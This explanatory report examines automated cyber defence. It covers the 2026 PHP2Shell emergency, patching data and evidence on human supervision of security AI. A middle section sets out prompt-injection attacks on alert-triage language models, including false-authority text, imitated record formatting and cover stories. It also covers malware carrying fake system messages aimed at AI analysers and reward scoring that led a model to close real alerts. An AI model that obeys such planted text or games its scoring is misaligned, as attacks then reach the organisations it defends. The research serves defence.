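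According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, the developers were slow to fix the first flaw partly because they feared the proposed repairs would stop existing programs from working. One developer had found signs of the flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to attack it, and the team could not agree on a repair. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, with help from an AI model, showed that an attacker could use the flaw, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee, later called the delay a "structural failure".

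The developers then had ten weeks to prepare the fixes, but most users had only hours to install them. News of the flaws leaked, Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and another company released repaired software early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet more than nine hours before the official release. Krebs's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had put blocking rules in place an hour before those scans began. Such rules can give users time to test a patch, but they were an imperfect substitute here. Fastly explains that the attack worked by making a request fail at a specific moment, so it had no fixed text for a filter to match.

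Many organisations chose to fail closed. British and American agencies advised anyone who could not patch to take their systems offline. According to Báo Mới's *Lỗ hổng PHP đe dọa an ninh mạng toàn cầu*, the British government shut 32 websites as a precaution, and the Japanese phone company SoftBank suspended its emergency alerts to mobile phones, including earthquake and tsunami warnings. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website carrying its advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

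The emergency also produced some of the direct evidence on centralised patching that the earlier comparison of enforcement measures lacked. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a patched version on 22 October.

| Who installs updates | Repaired after two days | After two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hosting company, for all its customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
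| Each server's owner | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the groups differed in other ways. Most of the owner-run sites that stayed unpatched were already out of date before the emergency. Some owners may also have installed a patch that did not change the version number, although IPinfo excluded the sites where it could detect this.

The hosting companies still had people in the process. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French company tested the fixes and had them reviewed twice before installing them on 5,000 servers. The company had to write its own fixes for eight old versions of PHP. With the official fix, a script that runs out of memory now stops at once, without the clean-up steps that its author may have relied on. Most website owners would never have heard of such effects, but a few engineers could look into them once on behalf of more than six million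 websites.

Engineers at the hosting company Webglobe updated the supported versions on 1,200 servers in about three hours, but they had to compromise to work that quickly. For one older version, they temporarily left out a little-used extension to avoid delaying the update, the company's technical director says in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the danger overblown. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins does not show whether it had. The attack was hard to carry out on real websites, which suggests that some of the shutdowns were unnecessary, but quick patching and the shutdowns themselves may also have kept the number down. Organisations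 had to decide on 21 October, before they knew any of this.

Installing the patch did not end the problem either. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that reopened a similar route of attack.

### The outages of November 2026

PHP was one of many emergencies. Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). If one fix in 1,000 broke something important, a customer who installed all of them would get a bad fix about once every 16 months at the earlier rate, but more than once a month at the new rate unless testing improved.

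Delaying a patch to test it has also become riskier. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to learn what was wrong with it, and Google reported in November that attackers were using AI models to do this. The same testers therefore have more fixes to check, just as each day of testing becomes more dangerous.

Several large systems failed within a week that month, and many people suspected hurried patches. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what the organisations had said. Observer adds details about Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control.

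| Organisation | Official explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer, together with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
| FAA | A new router flooded the network while a contractor was replacing copper lines |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patching after the PHP alert |

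Officials attributed only the NSA outage to such patching. The agency described it as routine maintenance, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made the connection with PHP. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* cites a newspaper report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws found by AI, but the published explanations do not support that. Replacing copper lines is not a security patch, and Microsoft has not said what its network fix was for.

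The connection could be less direct. A columnist for Observer, who advises technology executives and claims no inside knowledge, suspects that staff overloaded with security fixes have less time to test everything else. This is plausible but would be hard to confirm from a report on any one outage, which might identify the faulty router but not what its installers had been too busy to check. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* quotes a security executive who warns that the timing alone does not establish a common cause.

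### Failures that nobody writes up

Incident reports, like accident investigations, cannot show how often automation worked unnoticed. Cloudflare rebuilt its feature file roughly 100,000 times a year, but nobody published an account of the files that arrived safely and helped block bots. CrowdStrike's analysis mentions several earlier releases of the same type of rule that caused no trouble, but not how many attacks they stopped. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports whether either product did more harm than good.

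The companies also wrote these accounts themselves. Both admitted embarrassing errors and gave enough technical detail for outsiders to check some of their claims, but they chose what to include.

People rarely report the small, scattered failures of manual work. Two weeks after the PHP fix, about 77% of the owner-run sites in IPinfo's sample still showed a vulnerable version. Any resulting break-ins will probably appear in the records one at a time, if the site owners notice them.

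## Evidence that attackers exploit automated defences

CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's defences failed by accident, but attackers can also make defences fail. They can disguise an attack to get it past a detector, corrupt the data the detector learns from, provoke the defence into blocking legitimate users, or plant instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Researchers have demonstrated all four methods in experiments, but the evidence from real attacks is much patchier.

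### Disguising the attack

A malware detector classifies a file by how closely it resembles known harmful and harmless files, so an attacker may be able to evade it by changing how a file looks without changing what it does. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this on MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. Padding malicious files with random bytes, or with bytes from harmless software, got at most 1% of them past the network. When the padding was calculated from full knowledge of the network's internals, one kilobyte got 2.6% of the files through and ten kilobytes got 16.8% through.

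Unfamiliar attacks were harder to detect than disguised ones. Canale also simulated the network of a large internet company and tuned a set of detection rules when the simulation had only 16 types of attack. The rules detected 85% of attacks of those types, but only 22% of attacks of ten types that he wrote later. An attacker may therefore be able to evade a detector without disguise, by using a type of attack its owners did not anticipate.

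The main countermeasure is to combine evidence from several systems, so that attackers have to disguise their activity in all of them. In Canale's simulation, following the links between people, devices and programs raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and the same limit of ten false alarms a day. The method still missed most attacks of new types, detecting 30% of them compared with 97% of familiar attacks.

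Attackers routinely disguise their activity as legitimate use. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) notes that they work through legitimate programs already on the victim's computer and through ordinary cloud services, which a detector cannot block without stopping other people's work. BlueAlpha, for example, used Cloudflare tunnels. Malware can also escape detection because it is new. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Apple computers, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea. A month after someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, none of the engines that inspect a file without running it had flagged it. Apple's own protection did recognise it, but only by a fingerprint of that exact file, which any small change would alter.

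AI models have so far been worse at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model averaged 100% on tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, which was almost the same as its predecessor's score.

### Corrupting what a detector learns

Many detectors learn what is normal from recent activity or from analysts' past verdicts. An attacker who can influence either may be able to train the detector to overlook an attack. Researchers call this poisoning.

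Canale's preferred way of combining signals shows how this could happen. It gives a rule less weight the more often the rule fires:

weight = score ÷ (1 + f/10)

where f is the number of times the rule fires in a day. A rule that fires 10 times a day keeps half its full weight, and one that fires 90 times keeps a tenth. This is a sensible way to quieten noisy rules. But when the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the warning about never-before-seen programs lost so much weight that detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. Those installations were innocent, but an attacker who could set off the same rule with harmless activity would presumably get the same benefit.

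Adding a second signal that does not depend on rarity helps. A classifier based on each file's contents caught 95% of these attacks by itself, but it raised 57 to 539 false alarms a day when harmless software came from an unfamiliar set of development tools.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies poisoning more directly, but it targets a filter that screens requests to a language model rather than a SOC's detector. The researchers corrupted the filter's training examples, which made it reject legitimate requests. They say users can remove the threat by inspecting their own software and configuration files, but this helps only if users suspect something.

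Security operations centres that learn from their analysts face a similar risk. In a survey, Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way to feed analysts' verdicts back into detection rules without risking blind spots that an attacker controls. When several organisations train a detector together, existing methods can limit the influence of a compromised participant, but none of the survey's 87 core studies involved joint training for screening alerts.

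Poisoning occurs outside the laboratory. A Google researcher wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. There seems to be no well-documented case of poisoning aimed at the alert screening in a security operations centre.

Training can also make a detector miss attacks when no attacker has interfered with it. Canale trained a small language model to triage alerts by giving it 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0.5 for sending a real attack to an analyst, and deducting 1 for closing a real attack. If an alert has a probability p of being real, closing it scores 1 − 2p points on average and sending it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43–86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, compared with 36% before. Canale suspects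 that the scoring caused the increase but could not prove it. If he is right, an attacker would only have to make an attack look less than 40% likely to be real for the model to close the alert.

### Provoking a defence into blocking

An automatic blocker acts on evidence that attackers can produce. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (2025) gives the example of cloud services whose customers share one outgoing internet address. An attacker can rent the same service and misbehave from that address. The target's defence then blocks the address, which also cuts off the innocent customers who share it. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) lists forged source addresses and deliberately provoked false alarms among the threats that designers of automatic blockers should expect. Reports of criminals deliberately triggering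 such blocks are scarce, perhaps because the victim sees only its own defence blocking customers.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm an automatic responder can do when an attacker triggers many alerts. An attack program had two hours in a network of 37 virtual machines used by simulated staff. Defenders could shut down a machine or disconnect it from the network. They lost points for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine they disabled, according to how important it was. In one setting, the attacker explored widely and scanned office computers that it could not capture. The scans raised alerts, and automatic defenders disconnected the computers.

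| Defender | Points lost to the attacker | Points lost to the defence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Program that acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Program trained in a simulator | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| The same, trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Two of the three defence programs did more damage overall than the attacker would have done on an undefended network. The attacker was not trying to provoke them, and the simulated staff caused some of the false alarms. But even without the staff, the program that acted on every alert lost 10,242 points through its own defensive actions when facing the attacker that explored the network, compared with 3,790 when facing an attacker that went straight for its target. Part of that difference is justified, because the exploring attacker also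 threatened more machines.

Including false alarms in the training cut the damage the defence itself caused by more than half, although the attacker then did more damage.

Another countermeasure is an extra check before any disruptive action. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under ordinary conditions such a check cannot increase the rate of wrongful disruption. The guarantee is weak because a check that blocked every action would also meet it.

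### Planting instructions for an AI agent

A language model that triages alerts has to read records of the attacker's activity, and these include text the attacker chose, such as attempted usernames, requested web addresses and program names. An attacker can put instructions for the model in any of these, a technique researchers call prompt injection.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted such messages in 120 artificial records of attacks and gave the records to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Some messages contained orders to ignore the model's instructions. Others were written as if they came from the SOC's own staff, or imitated the formatting that marks the end of a record and then added a verdict that the activity was harmless. Pandey and Bhujang also tried three defences. The first labelled every field as untrusted data, and the other two each added a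 further measure to the labels.

| Planted text and the model's task | No defence | Labels | Labels, suspicious phrases removed | Labels, answers limited to set forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct order, judging the record | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False authority, judging the record | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Imitated formatting, summarising the record | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Average of all attacks and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

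The manipulated summaries usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright. A program that looked only for an explicit "benign" verdict would have missed nearly all of them.

Canale also tested models newer than gpt-4o-mini, which was old by 2026, against a tougher opponent. This was a program that wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, checked whether the model closed the alert, and tried again if it had not. Within eight attempts, the program got Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close the alerts for 56% of the attacks that the model would otherwise have kept open. The stronger Gemini 4 closed 17%, or about four out of 24, at the first attempt, and three further attempts did not raise that figure. The successful texts contained cover stories instead of orders, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair. Telling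 a model to treat every field as data offers little protection against this, because the model can still base its decision on false data.

A fixed rule that let the model close only low-risk alerts, and only when it was highly confident, reduced these rates to 30% and 8%. Canale's complete system also sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts, so 102 of the 127 attacks it detected reached them whatever the model decided. The attacking program targeted seven of the others and twice got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but each attack had set off another alert that stayed open. Seven is a small sample, and in later simulations the model missed four attacks without any planted text. With neither planted text nor these limits, models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also missed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

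*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of planted instructions, a public contest. The contest used agents that handled email, wrote software or used websites, but no SOC agents. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025, and generally had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, depending on the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 tries against the most resistant model and in 8 against the least resistant. Participants could see the agent's task and its replies, so they knew more than real attackers usually do.

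Criminals have started trying to manipulate the AI tools that analyse malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes prototype malware that contained a direct order to any AI model analysing it. The order failed against some models. A year later, the Gaslight malware carried 38 fake system messages about expired logins, full disks and similar faults, apparently to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and reports no case in which the messages worked. It advises makers of such tools to be prepared to keep hostile text away from the model entirely.

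### Attacks on people, and errors in common

Attackers also exploit people's weaknesses. They have long used deception to do this, and the cover stories that fooled Canale's models might fool a human analyst too.

Attackers can also flood analysts with alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts or skim them by severity, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. In Canale's simulation, one detection system found 62% of attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day, but 32% after the company and its traffic grew tenfold. The simulation modelled ordinary growth, but a deliberate flood could have a similar effect.

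An attacker who has a stolen password may try to log in repeatedly, sending the owner's phone an approval request each time, until the owner gives in out of annoyance. Uber said in 2022 that an intruder had got into a contractor's account this way. A program would not approve a request out of annoyance, and passkeys, which prove the user's identity from their own device, don't use remote approval requests.

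If people and programs fall for different attacks, using both should help. Suppose that a program misses a share m of attacks, and that a person who checks its decisions misses a share c of those. The share that gets past both is

m × c

Suppose a program and a person each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, the person also misses 10% of the attacks that the program missed, so only 1% of all attacks get through. But if the person misses half of the attacks that the program missed, 5% get through, even though each still misses 10% overall.

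The overlap probably depends on the attack. Calculated padding should affect only the program, and an analyst would probably notice odd formatting in a web address. A good cover story could deceive both the program and the analyst, and so could a stolen account like the four at the supercomputing centre that raised no relevant network alert. None of these studies gave the same disguised attacks to both analysts and a model, so c remains unknown. c is probably high if the person reads only the model's summary, which was the easiest output to corrupt in Pandey and Bhujang's test.

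Adding a second AI model has the same limitation. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. But they also found 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen but against none of the closed commercial models, so models do not share all their weaknesses.

### Attacks too fast for approval

The strongest counterargument, which changed Schneier's mind, is that automated defences are faster, so one that attackers can sometimes trick may still be better than one that waits for a person. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* and *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) both call for defences that match the pace of AI attackers.

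If a person would always make the right decision after a delay, blocking at once is better than waiting when

q × H > (1 − q) × W

where q is the chance that the alert is real, H the harm an attacker does during the delay, and W the harm from a wrong block. With invented figures of 20% for q and £500 for W, immediate blocking pays if the attacker would do more than £2,000 of damage during the delay. Faster attackers increase H, which favours automation. But attackers who provoke false alarms reduce q. If they bring it down to 2%, the damage has to exceed £24,500. Speed is therefore a better argument for automatic action on alerts that outsiders cannot easily set off.

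The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a test that gives some idea of how fast AI attackers are. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes.

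Automatic protection was running on the network's computers and did not stop the models. No analysts or AI responders were active, so the test does not compare human defence with automated defence. The models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

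Even five hours is long enough for a person to approve an action if something raises an alert and somebody reads it. But the models spent part of that time inventing techniques, and an attacker who already had them could presumably move faster. Single steps can also be very quick. The intruder at the supercomputing centre was downloading files within two minutes of getting in.

AI defenders can obstruct AI attackers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack several practice networks. It achieved 41–100% of its goals without AI defenders and 0–55% with them. In one company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending. The lead researchers work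 for a robot security company. They judged defenders by the attacker's progress, so a defender could score well even if it disrupted legitimate work.

*Certifying Ghosts* cites a series of 23 contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3% of flaws while AI attackers got in through 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant once defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion.

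Of these studies, only the one by Nyberg and colleagues directly compared people with automated defenders. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same task as the programs. The two who faced the exploring attacker lost about a third as many points as the best program, mainly because they ignored false alarms. The other three faced the attacker that went straight for its target. They lost 2,956 points on average, compared with 5,812 for the best program, but a defender that did nothing would have lost only 2,883.

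Five people are too few for a firm conclusion. The people could read the detailed event logs, while the programs saw only a simplified version. The programs were also small trained networks, not modern language models. Above all, the attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals, so the programs gained little from checking for new alerts every 30 seconds. An attacker that finished in five minutes might have reversed the result, but the researchers did not test one.

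## Whether people can supervise automated defences

In the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, people defended the network themselves. Many organisations instead want a program to defend the network while a person supervises it. The supervisor has to notice when the program is wrong, which is a different skill from making the decision unaided. European law will soon require such supervision for some AI systems.

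### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to INNOQ's summary, *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor, understand, intervene in and override the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

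The law requires overseers to stay aware of their own automation bias, but a person can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also points out that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised the bias.

These rules don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure and workforce management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

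Tools used only for cybersecurity probably fall outside Article 14. AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and recital 55 of the original Act says that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding as its articles are. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, calls the concept of a safety component crucial for classifying some systems, so their classification depends heavily on how regulators interpret it. A cybersecurity tool with a second purpose might still be covered. For example, a program that monitors staff for signs of data theft could count as workforce management if managers also used it to judge employees' conduct.

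Most SOCs could therefore automate their responses without having to satisfy Article 14. Many rely on human oversight anyway, and make the same assumption that a person who can override the machine will know when to do so.

### A trial with 167 analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the most direct test of that assumption in security. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, decides whether each one is malicious and writes a short explanation. In normal use it closes the reports it judges harmless, and analysts see only the emails it flags.

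Bono recruited professional analysts from outside Microsoft, excluded 13 who scored below 40%, and analysed the results of 167. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- A control group of 52 worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order.
- An "aware" group of 56 saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, with its verdicts and explanations. Bono told them how often the agent was right.
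- A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

Bono had no group in which the agent worked alone, but he reports that it correctly classified all 93 real emails he drew from, 11 of them malicious. Because the agent made no errors, he created some by reversing verdicts and attaching explanations from similar emails. Each analyst saw 25 emails, including one attack marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as an attack. In the verdicts shown to analysts, the agent therefore caught four of the five attacks, and four of its five flags were correct. Bono says these rates are close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples.

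His main result is a calculation that analysts with the agent could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. It assumes that the agent is perfect and that analysts read only the emails it flags, but in the trial they read all 25.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Without the agent, an analyst opens about 8.5 emails to reach each malicious one (93 ÷ 11), while a perfect filter would leave her only the malicious ones. The gain is smaller than a factor of 8.5 partly because analysts with the agent spent longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but its totals for the whole queue make sense only in minutes.) If the agent is 80% accurate and 20% of the emails are malicious, the gain falls to a factor of 3.1.

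When analysts checked every verdict, the agent saved them little or no time. The aware group took 50.5 minutes to finish the queue and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When the agent was wrong

Bono compared how often the two groups reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw that verdict, so its figures show how often analysts would have agreed with the agent anyway.

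| The agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The agent's false alarms made little difference, since about half of each group thought those emails were malicious. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had cleared, while analysts working alone missed 17%. Each analyst saw only one such attack, so these figures represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, though a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Students in the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues similarly overlooked problems that their automated aid did not report.

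Bono stresses that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. He also concludes that showing them the emails it has cleared has little benefit, because they tend to agree with it. But the aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and the control group caught 83%. These results therefore also support having people check some of the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

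The trial's percentages also allow a comparison that Bono does not make. Suppose employees report 500 emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent and analysts are as accurate as they were in the trial.

| Arrangement | Emails people read | Attacks missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 500 | 18 | 143 |
| People check every verdict | 500 | 19 | 64 |
| People check only flagged emails | 100 | 30 | 11 |
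| Agent alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the third arrangement, which is how Microsoft's product works, the agent misses 20 attacks and the analysts then wrongly reject about 10 of the 80 it correctly flagged, so about 10 more attacks are missed than if the agent worked alone. The analysts also roughly halve the number of false alarms. That could justify the extra missed attacks if a false alarm locks somebody's account, but might not if it only deletes a newsletter.

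If the agent were perfect, analysts could only make its results less accurate. They confirmed 88% of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged, so they would have rejected the other 12%. Bono reports a 77% improvement in accuracy for this case because he compares analysts who have the agent with analysts who don't. He measures accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that are malicious with the share of attacks caught. The score rose from 0.53 without the agent to 0.93 with it, but the agent alone would have scored 1.

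These results don't prove that the agent should work alone. Only 11 of the real emails were malicious, and an agent that catches 76% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 11. The invented errors may also have been too easy to spot. The agent had recognised those attacks before Bono reversed its verdicts, whereas an attack that fools the agent is probably harder for people too. The scoring may partly explain the analysts' eagerness to raise alarms, because it gave them four points for catching an attack and one for recognising a harmless email.

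### Microsoft's earlier studies

Microsoft's earlier studies of AI assistance in security reveal less about supervision. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), outside participants used Security Copilot, an assistant based on a language model, to summarise incidents, analyse scripts, write reports and choose responses. Both novices and professionals were faster and more accurate with it. A later Microsoft paper reports a time saving of 23%.

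The later paper, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), used records from live operations to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the others. The estimates were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but neither was distinguishable from no change. Organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot, and the researchers warn that one might buy it in the same year that it hires more analysts, which could also speed up resolution.

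Resolving incidents faster is an improvement only if they are resolved correctly. Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, tried to measure this by counting how often people reopened closed incidents. They estimated that adoption reduced the probability of reopening by 68%. They excluded about 12% of the data from this analysis as anomalous, including organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. Without any exclusions, the estimated reduction was 19% and not statistically significant.

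The reopening rate is also a weak measure of supervision, because an incident gets reopened only if somebody discovers the mistake. If analysts trusted the assistant too much and never looked at a wrongly closed incident again, the rate would fall.

### When two judges are better than one

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, tested people and models separately and together. They asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify intrusions in network data, sometimes alone and sometimes with a language model they could question. A few people did both tasks, and none of those who judged the network data was a professional analyst.

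| Task and measure | Model alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing: attacks caught | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing: flagged items that were attacks | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing: F1 score | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Intrusions: attacks caught | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusions: flagged items that were attacks | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusions: F1 score | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

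On both tasks, people and model together had a higher F1 score than either alone, partly because of their different strengths and weaknesses. For example, the phishing model caught every attack but raised too many false alarms, which people could reject.

The scores for the models alone are very uncertain, though, because the phishing task used only six emails and the intrusion task only four traffic samples. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first and then with the model, so practice may account for part of the gain. The models were also old, with the smallest version of Llama 2 used for phishing and GPT-4 for intrusion.

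Participants were more likely to follow the phishing model when its answer sounded confident, whether or not it was right. A definite answer multiplied the odds of their following it by nearly five. Across both tasks, participants corrected a mistake after hearing a model's answer in 28 cases, and abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 8. In another 14 cases, they ignored correct advice. Hearing a model's answer did more good than harm here, but training a model to sound confident could change that balance without making it more accurate.

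A much larger body of evidence is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Measured against the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

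The two security trials fit that last pattern reasonably well. In the CSIRO experiment, people were about as good as the models or slightly better, and the combination beat both. In Microsoft's trial, the agent was far better than the analysts on the real emails, and adding analysts would have reduced the number of attacks caught. If the pattern holds, human checking will help less as models improve, and may do harm on tasks where the model is clearly better. Few of the pooled experiments concerned security, and most predate the current models, so an organisation would need to test both its analysts and its model on its own alerts.

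An experiment on summarising security incidents also fits the finding on creative tasks. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which Kramer and colleagues ran with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked with the model, they spent less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

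### How analysts use language models at work

Analysts who can choose how to use language models seem to use them mostly to understand what they are looking at. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Singh and colleagues of 45 analysts in one SOC, who sent a model 3,090 queries over ten months. About 31% of the queries were about what a command did. The analysts mainly wanted help interpreting evidence and gathering context, and seldom used the model for high-stakes decisions.

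Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Most of them valued language models for routine work such as writing reports, but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the schedule.

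The interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest risk, above fabricated answers. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that people could skip the review once because the model has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody has approved. Some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. Models are supposed to help junior staff most, so the people who rely on them most may be the least able to supervise them.

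Many wanted the model to explain its answers and cite its sources, but others doubted that this would help, since a model can give sound reasons for a wrong answer. A study cited by Hahn and colleagues gives some support to this doubt. Analysts in a working SOC rarely used an AI tool's built-in explanations, and the explanations did not make them more accurate.

A majority thought that models should err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm, but it would add to the queues that already overwhelm SOCs. It would also give people more false alarms to catch, and the analysts in Microsoft's trial agreed with more than half of the agent's false alarms.

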